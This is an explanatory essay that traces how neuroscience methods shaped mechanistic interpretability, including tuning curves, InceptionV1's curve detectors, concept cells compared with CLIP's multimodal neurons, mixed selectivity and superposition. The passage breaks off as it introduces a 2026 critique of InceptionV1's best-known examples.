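# How neuroscience methods and researchers have shaped mechanistic interpretability

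## The two fields and how to tell borrowing from resemblance

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying its internal parts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) defines it as the search for the "features, circuits, and learned algorithms" that produce a network's behaviour. Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem in brains for much longer, and many interpretability tools resemble theirs, but only some came from neuroscience. Identifying which ones did takes some vocabulary from both fields and a little history.

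### Inside an artificial network

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives from other neurons by a weight, adds the results and usually applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum. A common rule, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative sums into zero. The neuron's output is a single number called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous one as input. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the final outputs are useful. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, researchers have to investigate what they do.

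*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports a car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Neurons in earlier layers respond to wheels and to car windows, and the car neuron has positive weights from the wheel neurons at the bottom of its patch of the image and from the window neurons at the top. To use invented numbers, suppose the wheel neuron outputs 2 and the window neuron 1.5, their weights are 0.8 and 0.6, and the car neuron subtracts a constant of 1. The sum is 1.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 1.5, so the car neuron is active. The front of a house has windows but no wheels, so the sum is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero.

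"Wheel", "window" and "car" are features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. These three features and the weights connecting them form a circuit. A feature doesn't need its own neuron. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a feature can be any direction in that space, that is, a particular mixture of neurons. In the layer after the car neuron, for example, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, a phenomenon called superposition.

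Chris Olah, who wrote most of *Zoom In* while at OpenAI and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, has conceded that "feature" is hard to define. If it means a property that people can name, it excludes anything a network represents that people have no name for. If it means any function of the input, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah settles, somewhat uneasily, on the independent units into which a network's activity can be divided. The question remains open, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the same activity could be divided into features other than those current methods extract.

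Language models need one more term. Nearly all of them are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this way of looking at them, and a review under the same title (2026) boils a single block of the model down to two lines:

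x₁ = x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀) + …

x₂ = x₁ + m(x₁)

Here x₀ is the stream as it enters the block. Each h is an attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another, and m is a layer of ordinary neurons. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can examine what any one component supplied, or remove it and see what changes.

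### What systems neuroscientists do

Systems neuroscience is the study of how groups of brain cells produce behaviour and cognition. A typical experiment has a stimulus, some recorded cells, a behaviour and, increasingly, an intervention. Hu and colleagues describe a good example, which Li and co-workers published in 2016. Mice had to wait briefly before making a movement. During this delay, activity in part of the motor cortex, on both sides of the brain, predicted which movement they would make. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. So either side can hold the plan, and an intact side can restore the other. Recording alone would not have revealed this, because cells on both sides predict the movement whether or not the two sides depend on each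 other.

Almost every step of such an experiment has a counterpart in an artificial network, where it is easier to carry out. The stimulus becomes an image or a sentence, the recorded cells become activations, and the silencing becomes an ablation, in which the researcher sets a component's output to zero or some neutral value.

### Olah's comparison of the two jobs

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (March 2021), Olah admitted that he knew little about neuroscience, then listed the reasons why his job was easier than a neuroscientist's. Neuroscientists record from a limited number of cells and have limited control over which ones. An interpretability researcher can record every neuron in a network as it processes millions of images, without recording noise or synaptic fatigue, and can study exactly the same neurons again the next day. The researcher also has every weight. Neuroscientists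 have put enormous effort into mapping the connectome, the graph of which cells connect to which, but Olah argued that even a finished map would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits.

The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while early vision in InceptionV1, generously defined, has about 1,000, because the network reuses the same weights at every position in the image. A small team can examine all 1,000. It can also create its own stimuli by starting from random noise and gradually adjusting the image to make a chosen neuron respond more strongly. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, which helps distinguish a dog-head detector from a dog-ear detector.

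Intervening on an artificial neural network takes almost no effort. Olah cites work in which Bau and colleagues switched off neurons in an image generator and the trees or windows vanished from its pictures. Different researchers can also study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 is a car detector, and anyone else can check this. A neuroscientist who finds a remarkable cell soon loses it, because the probe comes out or the animal dies.

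Most of this still holds, but some of the differences have narrowed. Connectomics now comes closer to providing what Olah thought was missing. Eyewire, a brain-mapping project, describes experiments that record cells' activity and then image the same cells with an electron microscope, in enough detail to measure the size of each synapse. The tissue has to be removed from the animal before imaging, so researchers can't run the experiment on it again. On the AI side, InceptionV1 was unusually easy to study because it was small and public. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) notes that models with billions of parameters have millions of neurons, far too many to study individually. Outsiders can also reach many commercial models only through an interface that hides the activations.

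Access also may not bring understanding. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) mentions the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have a full map of its neurons and their connections, but the map alone has not explained how the worm behaves. This objection to Olah is weaker than it sounds, because he said that a wiring map without connection strengths is not enough. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a complete parts list will explain most of how a system works.

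Olah's list also leaves out some advantages that neuroscientists have. The brain is divided into anatomical regions and cell types, and much was known about what those regions do before transformers existed. Evolution may have made this division useful, since He and colleagues report the argument that selection favours modular brains because separate modules save energy and can change without disrupting everything else. Learning in the brain may also rely on more local signals than the training of artificial networks, where one overall error drives the change in every weight. If so, functions could be easier to locate in a brain than in a network. He and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, and their review also contains reasons for doubt. Recordings in mice show information about stimuli and behavioural state in populations across the brain, and chemical signals can switch a single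 circuit from one function to another. Anatomy looks like a real advantage, but nobody has measured how large it is. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) suggests giving AI models constraints that resemble evolution and development, as one way to get from predicting brain activity well to explaining it.

Olah made the case for access again in March 2026, in a keynote to neuroscientists at the Cosyne conference. He argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers cannot understand the models, they probably cannot understand the brain either, and he asked the audience to help. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account, accepts his technical points but reports that the talk was poorly received. Many of the people still in the field are there because they want to understand animals and brains, so the fact that language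 models are easier to study gives them little reason to study them.

### Where interpretability came from

*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 in Distill, an online machine-learning journal that Olah edited. At the time, most interpretability research was on computer vision, and most of that work used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah, who wanted a name that would distinguish the study of circuits from work on saliency.

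*Zoom In* proposes an approach "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology". It claims that features are the basic units of a neural network, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. These three claims are modelled on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. The paper also borrows methods. It gives seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves, and describes several of these arguments, including those based on tuning curves, as classic methods of visual neuroscience. In the acknowledgements, Olah and colleagues thank neuroscientists for "hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses" in the work.

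In 2021 the same line of research, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, and the researchers' preferred comparison changed too. In a 2022 note, Olah likens a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, its activations to the program's memory, and the researcher to a reverse engineer. This comparison makes earlier borrowing from neuroscience easier to miss, but it isn't evidence about where the methods came from.

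Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were interpreting language models before mechanistic interpretability researchers took up the subject. They had published analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar since at least 2016, and from 2018 they had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information out of a network's activations. They also studied single neurons and tested some of their findings by intervening on the network. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the mechanistic interpretability researchers came largely from outside NLP, often because they worried that AI might threaten human survival, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums. Members of the NLP community complained publicly that these researchers kept reinventing their tools.

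Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use as a result. Strictly, it describes work that identifies the causal steps between a network's input and its output. More loosely, it covers any study of a model's internals. It can also mean any work by the newer community, or all interpretability research. The loose technical sense is the most useful for tracing methods because it does not depend on which community a researcher belongs to.

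The split matters when tracing where a technique came from. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A popular guide to the newer field credited the technique to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Citations between two fields deserve at least as much suspicion, since even within one small field they can miss work from two years earlier. A technique that resembles one from neuroscience may have reached its users through linguistics.

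### Borrowing, rediscovery and analogy

A likeness between the two fields can come about in three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

In *documented borrowing*, researchers cite the neuroscience they took a method from, or they trained in neuroscience themselves. Tuning curves are a clear case, since *Zoom In* attributes them to visual neuroscience and thanks Brian Wandell, a vision scientist, for pressing its authors in 2019 about not using them.

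*Independent rediscovery* means that interpretability researchers found something neuroscientists had already found, without starting from the earlier result. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah recalls that his group "kept finding things that were previously discovered by neuroscientists". The most recent example he gave was neurons in the image-and-text model CLIP that respond to one subject across different media, much like the human "concept cells" that respond to a particular celebrity.

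*Analogy drawn afterwards* covers cases where someone notices a likeness between two things that already exist. For example, Davies and Khakzar compare the turn from saliency maps to internal mechanisms with psychology's turn from behaviourism to the study of mental representations.

Borrowing and resemblance are easy to confuse. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) remarks that many interpretability methods resemble those of brain imaging and gives two examples. One is representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists developed for brain recordings and researchers later applied to artificial networks. The other is the linear probe, which the book calls "essentially equivalent" to an established way of decoding brain scans. Similarity analysis was therefore borrowed, but the passage gives no such history for probes, and two groups with lists of numbers and a property to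 predict could easily have thought of the same classifier independently.

Borrowing, rediscovery and analogy drawn afterwards also support different conclusions. Researchers who borrow a method can also use the published criticism of it, so it is fair to ask whether they did. A rediscovery is evidence that brains and artificial networks share something, but only to the extent that the two discoveries were independent. That is hard to establish, because artificial networks began as loose imitations of brains and the people who study them read neuroscience. The similarity may also come from the method, since two groups that both look for selective neurons will both tend to report them. An analogy drawn afterwards can at most suggest what to test.

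Hu and colleagues describe a case that is hard to classify as borrowing or resemblance. Neuroscientists began with single selective cells, then moved to populations, and learned that a cell's selectivity and its contribution to behaviour are separate questions. Work on artificial vision networks then followed what Hu and colleagues call a "remarkably similar historical path", even though the neuroscience findings were already published. Researchers found units that responded to recognisable objects, and only later found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. Perhaps they borrowed the experiments without the cautions that went with them. Or perhaps any field that studies a large network starts with single units because they are the easiest to measure.

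## Tuning curves and the study of single neurons

A tuning curve plots a neuron's average response against one property of the stimulus. It replaces a loose description, such as "this cell responds to vertical lines," with numbers that another laboratory can check. Interpretability researchers borrowed the method openly from visual neuroscience.

### Measuring a tuning curve

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats in 1958, using equipment built for studying the retina, whose cells respond to small spots of light. In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalls that the cortical cells did not respond to spots for about a month. Then, after three or four fruitless hours with one cell, they slid in a piece of glass with a black dot on it, and the cell began firing rapidly. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow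 that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, rather than to the dot, and it did so only when the shadow was within a narrow range of angles.

In their first paper on the subject, *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) rotated a slit of light over a cell's receptive field, the patch of retina from which light can influence the cell. A horizontal slit had no effect, but as the slit approached vertical, the cell began to respond, and its response quickly rose to a maximum. Using spots of light, they had already found that light excited this cell in a narrow vertical strip and inhibited it on either side. A vertical slit could therefore fill the strip, while a horizontal one covered a little of it and more of the inhibitory flanks. Hubel and Wiesel recorded several hundred cells but based their findings on 45, each studied for two to nine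 hours.

Brain cells are noisy, so experimenters repeat each angle and average the results. *Adaptation Shifts Preferred Orientation of Tuning Curve in the Mouse Visual Cortex*, for example, used 25 trials per orientation. They then fit a bell-shaped curve to the averages, often a Gaussian:

R(θ) = R₀ + A · exp(−(θ − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here θ is the angle of the bar, μ is the preferred orientation (the angle with the strongest response), R₀ is the baseline, A is the height of the peak above the baseline, and σ sets the width. A hypothetical cell might have μ = 90° (vertical), R₀ = 2 spikes per second, A = 20 and σ = 20°. A vertical bar produces 22 spikes per second. Tilting it by 20° gives 2 + 20 × 0.61, or about 14, and tilting it by 40° gives about 5. A horizontal bar leaves the cell at its baseline of 2. Papers usually report the full width at half height, which is about 2.35σ, or 47° for this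 cell.

A bar turned through 180° looks the same, so the formula should repeat every 180°. *Sensory experience modifies feature map relationships in visual cortex* replaces the exponent with k(cos 2(θ − μ) − 1), where k sets the width, and the curves fit most cells closely. But the bell shape doesn't suit every cell. *Basal forebrain activation controls contrast sensitivity in primary visual cortex*, which uses repeating Gaussians, reports good fits for 60 of 84 single neurons.

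Even a perfect fit describes only part of a cell's behaviour. *Sensory experience* varied the angle of its patterns but kept their size, position and stripe spacing at the values that suited each cell best. The curve might look different at other values. Measuring can also change the cell. In the mouse study, 12 minutes of exposure to one orientation shifted the preferred orientation. An artificial neuron has no noise or fatigue, so one presentation of each stimulus is enough.

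### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) applied these methods to ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1. At the time, many researchers doubted that artificial neurons detect anything people could name. Curves made a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agreed that networks detect, and because a curve of known radius and angle is easy to draw. The study took months, though the team had expected it to take a week.

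In one set of experiments, they drew curves of varying orientation and radius and recorded each neuron's response, a method modelled on experiments with curve-detecting cells in brains. (Neuroscientists still do similar work. For example, *Representation of Natural Contours by a Neural Population in Monkey V4* fits tuning curves for both curvature and orientation.) The best drawings pushed a neuron's activation as high as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. To test whether the neurons would respond to any shape at the right angle, the team drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them into arcs. The peak response rose as the corners became rounder. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons are fragile curve detectors.

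The team introduced the radial tuning curve, which wraps the usual graph around a circle, to compare a whole family of neurons. The direction from the centre gives the orientation of the stimulus, and the distance gives the strength of the response. Together the ten neurons covered most of the circle but left two large gaps near the top. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later made the same plots for features found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that can pick out features spread over several neurons. Some of these features filled gaps in the family, so the original plot had correctly shown that something was missing, though no search through individual neurons would have found it.

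Drawings are artificial, so the team also used photographs. When they rotated a photograph that activated one curve neuron, that neuron's response faded and the response of the neuron tuned to the next orientation grew. Nick Cammarata then hand-sorted more than 800 image patches from across the full activation range of one neuron, 3b:379, without seeing its activations. Strong activations went with clear curves at the expected angle, and weaker ones with flat or tilted curves. The most negative values, before the ReLU set them to zero, went with curves facing another way.

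Photographs alone left open whether 3b:379 detected curves or clocks, because many of the images that activated it most strongly were of clocks. The team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379, which gives that input's exact contribution, and turned the contributions into pictures, which showed curves. The images that the team generated from noise to maximise the neuron's activation also showed curves, even when the team rewarded variety. Olah and colleagues treat such images as causal evidence. Hu and colleagues are more wary, and cite work showing that these visualisations can look convincing even when they are only weakly connected to the model's computation.

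The weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on choosing images. Olah and colleagues examined the connections from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. These connections form a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position, and the strong positive weights lie along a curve. The later neuron adds up evidence for small pieces of the curve where they should appear. The next layer combines curve detectors into detectors for circles and spirals. Many smaller weights remain unexplained.

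If this account is right, someone should be able to build a curve detector from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, setting every weight by hand instead of training the network. Their artificial neurons behaved approximately like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence for the account, because one that left out an essential step would probably have produced neurons that didn't work. But the comparison used drawn curves, so 3b:379 could still have a rare second function that the copy lacks.

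Drawn stimuli, natural images and tuning curves all come from visual neuroscience. Generating an ideal stimulus is harder in a brain but possible. Cammarata and colleagues mention a team that did something similar with a macaque cell and got a circular shape with lines sticking out of it. InceptionV1's curve detectors also respond to small lines at right angles to the curve, and nobody knows why. A neuroscientist could not have matched the work on weights, however. More than twenty years after discovering orientation tuning, Hubel could only suggest a plausible wiring, in which several cells with receptive fields in a row feed one cortical cell, and he said the exact connections were still unknown.

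### Concept cells and CLIP's multimodal neurons

An experimenter can vary an angle smoothly but not a person's identity, so *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) used many different pictures of the same person or thing to study cells deep in the human temporal lobe. The subjects were eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. A first session used about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. A later session added three to eight variants of each picture that had produced a response.

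They recorded 993 units, about two-thirds of which were "multi-units", signals from several cells that the electrode could not separate. Of the total, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject. One cell responded to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston by herself and to almost nothing else. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. It seems to have responded to what the patient believed the picture showed, although the two buildings also look rather alike.

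*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports something similar in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. The article credits Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov with discovering the Spider-Man neuron and Cammarata with drawing the connection with the brain, which suggests that this was a rediscovery.

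In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says it is tempting to conclude from such parallels that networks find basic building blocks of vision that humans share. Goh and colleagues suggest that abstract visual features may follow naturally from training a model to align pictures with text, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues think the cell responses they recorded probably come from experiencing different pictures and words in association with the same person. If both are right, the parallels may have more to do with faces and names appearing together than with shared building blocks of vision.

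Responses also seem to fall off more gradually in CLIP's neurons than in those of the human temporal lobe. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images for a CLIP neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Among images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% related to him. The neuron responds more weakly to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and its response generally tracks how closely people associate someone with Trump. Human cells can also respond to associated people. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the Aniston cell responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. But Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, found that such cells are close to all-or-none. They showed each stimulus 30 times, where earlier studies had used six. When a cell responded to two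 pictures of the same person, the strengths differed significantly in only 20% of pairs. For cells that responded to two different people, the figure from an earlier dataset was 14%, though noise could hide small differences.

It is also hard to compare how common these neurons are. Goh and colleagues could search a large dataset for images that activate a neuron, and they judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable. A patient sees only about a hundred pictures. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units. They excluded 25 that responded to more than one picture and found 314 that responded to exactly one, 86 of which also responded to the written name. They point out that any of the silent units might have proved to be a concept cell if the patient had seen the right picture. Quian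 Quiroga and colleagues had the opposite worry, that if half an hour is enough to find a picture that drives a cell, the cell probably responds to other things too.

Concept cells also differ from CLIP's neurons in their link to memory. Niediek and colleagues had patients learn a story and recall it, and concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the seconds before the relevant picture appeared. CLIP's vision neurons only process the image they are given. Goh and colleagues quote Quian Quiroga on the significance of his cells but cut the part about memory as less relevant to their work. They also avoid the term "concept neurons" because they think it might encourage people to read too much into the artificial ones. There is some reason for that caution, since CLIP classified a picture of a meerkat as an iPod with 95.5% confidence when they wrote "iPod" across it several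 times.

### What the study of single neurons misses

Hubel and Wiesel missed orientation tuning for a month because they were using spots as stimuli. The choice of stimuli can also mislead researchers studying an artificial network, however good their access to it. Neuron 4a:406, in the layer after 3b, has a tuning curve measured with drawn arcs that makes it look like an upward-facing curve detector with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

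Looking only at the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly, which is the usual shortcut, would not have helped the researchers much. Neuron 3b:379 is active for about 11% of image patches, usually weakly. Strong activations are so rare that they don't show up on a plot of how often each level occurs. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation level by its size as well as its frequency. On this measure, clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total output. The top examples alone would not have shown that the other 45% needed explaining. The researchers attributed it to labelling errors and noisy images, and their visualizations of the inputs' contributions did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This check isn't fully independent, because the visualizations are built from the previous layer's features, many of which are themselves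 lines and curves.

Tuning curves are hard to use with language models because most of what these models represent has no obvious scale. A bar can take any angle between 0° and 180°, but no series of small steps leads from the word "cat" to the word "treaty", so researchers collect examples instead. Some measurable scales do exist, such as the size of a number or the position of a word in a passage. CLIP contains a neuron for the letters "-ing" whose response falls roughly with the number of single-letter edits separating a string from its target.

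No one can label 800 examples by hand for each of millions of neurons, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. One model proposes a description of a neuron based on passages that activate it. Another uses only that description to predict the neuron's activations on new passages, and the description is scored by how closely the predictions match the real values. This saves labour, but a description based only on the strongest activations can still be wrong about most of the cases in which the neuron is active, and testing it on equally strong activations will not reveal the error.

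A perfect description of every neuron could still miss some of what a model represents. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but found none, and they could not break the model's answer down into neurons for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city". They concluded that the information must be somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction across many neurons.

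## Population codes, mixed selectivity and superposition

The missing San Francisco neuron has a parallel in neuroscience. According to Hu and colleagues, some neuroscientists in the 1960s and 1970s proposed that the brain represents each familiar object with a dedicated "gnostic" cell. The rival idea was a population code, in which many cells jointly carry a piece of information. Interpretability researchers also moved on from single neurons, but in October 2026 one of the people who helped start that shift argued that it was based on a misreading.

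### The population vector

In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and his co-workers recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as they reached towards targets. Each cell fired most for reaches in its preferred direction, and its firing rate varied roughly with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the reach. Most cells were therefore somewhat active during most reaches, and one cell's firing was not enough to identify the direction. For example, a cell that prefers 90° fires equally for reaches at 60° and 120°.

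Georgopoulos's solution was to treat each cell as an arrow pointing in its preferred direction, scale the arrow by how far the cell's firing was from its average, and add up the arrows:

P = Σᵢ (rᵢ − bᵢ) cᵢ

Here rᵢ is the firing rate of cell i, bᵢ is its average rate over all directions, and cᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in its preferred direction. The sum, P, is the population vector. Take four invented cells that prefer right, up, left and down. Each averages 20 spikes per second and varies by up to 10. A reach at 30° above rightward gives:

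| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from average | Contribution (right, up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (right) | 28.66 | +8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 90° (up) | 25 | +5 | (0, 5) |
| 180° (left) | 11.34 | −8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 270° (down) | 15 | −5 | (0, 5) |

The total is (17.32, 10), which points at 30°. The cell that prefers left contributes by firing less than usual. If that cell dies, the total becomes (8.66, 10) and the estimate shifts to 49°, because the remaining preferred directions no longer balance. With hundreds of cells, losing one would make little difference.

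Each of these cells is still easy to describe, since it has one preferred direction and a smooth tuning curve, and only the readout requires the whole group. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and following rules, are harder to describe.

### Mixed selectivity

Many prefrontal cells respond to combinations of task variables, such as a particular object during a particular task. This mixed selectivity makes a cell's response look disorderly when plotted against one variable at a time. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys remembering sequences of objects. They could still decode the task variables from the population after excluding the cells that were individually selective for them.

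A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two tasks, A and B, and two objects, 1 and 2. One cell fires for object 1 in task A and for object 2 in task B. Averaged over the objects, it is equally active in both tasks, so it would fail a test for task selectivity. A second cell fires for object 1 in either task, so it can't identify the task on its own either. But the two cells together can. If both fire, the task is A, and if only the first fires, the task is B.

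Rigotti and colleagues also argued that mixing is useful to the brain. Suppose a downstream cell computes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold, which makes it a linear readout. It should fire for object 1 in task A and for object 2 in task B, but not for the other two combinations. Give it two "pure" inputs: a is 1 in task A and 0 in task B, and o is 1 for object 1 and 0 for object 2. With weights w and v and threshold t, it needs:

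- w + v > t (task A, object 1)
- 0 > t (task B, object 2)
- w ≤ t (task A, object 2)
- v ≤ t (task B, object 1)

Adding the first two lines gives w + v > 2t, and adding the last two gives w + v ≤ 2t, so no choice of weights can satisfy both. Adding a mixed cell, m, that fires only for object 1 in task A solves this. The sum −a − o + 2m equals 0 in the two cases where the readout should fire and −1 in the other two, so a threshold of −0.5 separates them.

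The two pure cells place the four situations at the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The mixed cell lifts one corner into a third dimension, where a flat plane can separate the two pairs. There are 16 ways to sort four situations into "fire" and "don't fire". A linear readout can produce 14 of them with the pure cells alone and all 16 once m is added. The mixing has to be non-linear, because a linear readout can already compute a + o from the pure cells.

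The monkeys' prefrontal activity did have many dimensions, and it had fewer on trials where the animals made mistakes. This correlation doesn't prove that losing dimensions caused the mistakes, but it is what one would expect if the monkeys relied on those dimensions.

### Polysemantic neurons and the toy model of superposition

Interpretability researchers also found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah and his co-authors called these neurons polysemantic and described one, 4e:55, in a late layer of InceptionV1, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons. It is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This is possible because a space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each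 other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show when this would pay off. It squeezes n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The list x holds the true strength of each feature, and h holds the m compressed numbers. Each column of W is the direction assigned to one feature. Wᵀ uses the same directions to read the features back out, b is a list of adjustable constants, and x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The experimenters also choose the sparsity S, the probability that a feature is absent from a given input. A feature that is present has a random strength between 0 and 1.

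The smallest case has two equally important features and one neuron. The first feature pushes the neuron up and the second pushes it down, so W = (1, −1), with b = 0. If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, then h = 0.8. The readout computes 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the second into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. But if the features are present at 0.8 and 0.5, they partly cancel, giving h = 0.3. The network then reconstructs them as 0.3 and 0, an error called interference.

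Two features can share a neuron with little error if they are sparse, because they rarely occur together. If each is present 10% of the time, both are present in 1% of inputs, and the average squared error is about 0.003. Reserving the neuron for one feature and always guessing the average value of the other gives about 0.031, roughly nine times as much. If both features are always present, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.33 compared with 0.08 for reserving the neuron.

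Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern with five features in two dimensions. With no sparsity, the trained network kept the two most important features, at right angles, and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature present at full strength also adds cos 72°, or 0.31, to the readout of each neighbour. A negative constant in b can remove this false signal. The constant also reduces the true signal, but longer directions can make up for that.

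In this model, rotating all the feature directions together leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because WᵀW stays the same. It is therefore arbitrary which features share a number in h. If real networks work like this, the things that activate a neuron may have no common theme, and researchers need another way to find the features. Many of them turned to sparse autoencoders for that reason. But the toy model's features are independent, and its designers chose them in advance. The model shows that a network can benefit from superposition under those conditions, not that InceptionV1 or a language model uses it.

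### Similar puzzles with different causes

Mixed selectivity and superposition both make single neurons hard to read, but for nearly opposite reasons. In the example above, the mixed cell spreads two variables over three dimensions, which lets a readout separate the conditions in more ways. Superposition packs many features into fewer dimensions. The mixed cell responds to the combination of object 1 and task A, whereas the cat-and-car neuron, on the superposition account, responds to either cats or cars. With plenty of spare neurons, a network would not need superposition, but a brain could still benefit from mixed selectivity.

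Polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition either. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three other ways polysemantic neurons can arise. The simplest needs only two features and two neurons. If the features are at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features. There is still a dimension for each feature, so the features don't interfere, and a researcher could separate them by rotating the axes by 45°.

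The citations suggest that interpretability researchers rediscovered the problem. According to the same post, neuroscientists were already discussing cells with multiple meanings in the 1960s, and Geoffrey Hinton was considering what might cause such units in artificial networks by the early 1980s. Yet *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces polysemanticity to work on artificial vision networks from 2016 and 2020, and superposition to Elhage and colleagues and a few other machine-learning papers, including a 2018 study of words with several meanings. It cites no brain recordings in the history of either idea. Hu and colleagues do cite Rigotti's experiment as a reason to look beyond single neurons, but they were writing in 2026, long after the field had already done so. Neuroscience could have had an indirect influence, since Hinton and other early neural-network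 researchers drew on it and on psychology, but the mathematics of the toy model does not come from research on the prefrontal cortex.

Rigotti's result shows that a population of neurons can contain information that single-cell tests miss. It gives no reason to think that artificial networks have more features to represent than they have neurons.

### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Nick Cammarata led the work on curve detectors, and in 2019 he and Olah found the car circuit described in *Zoom In*. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that both of the famous examples from InceptionV1 were mistakes.

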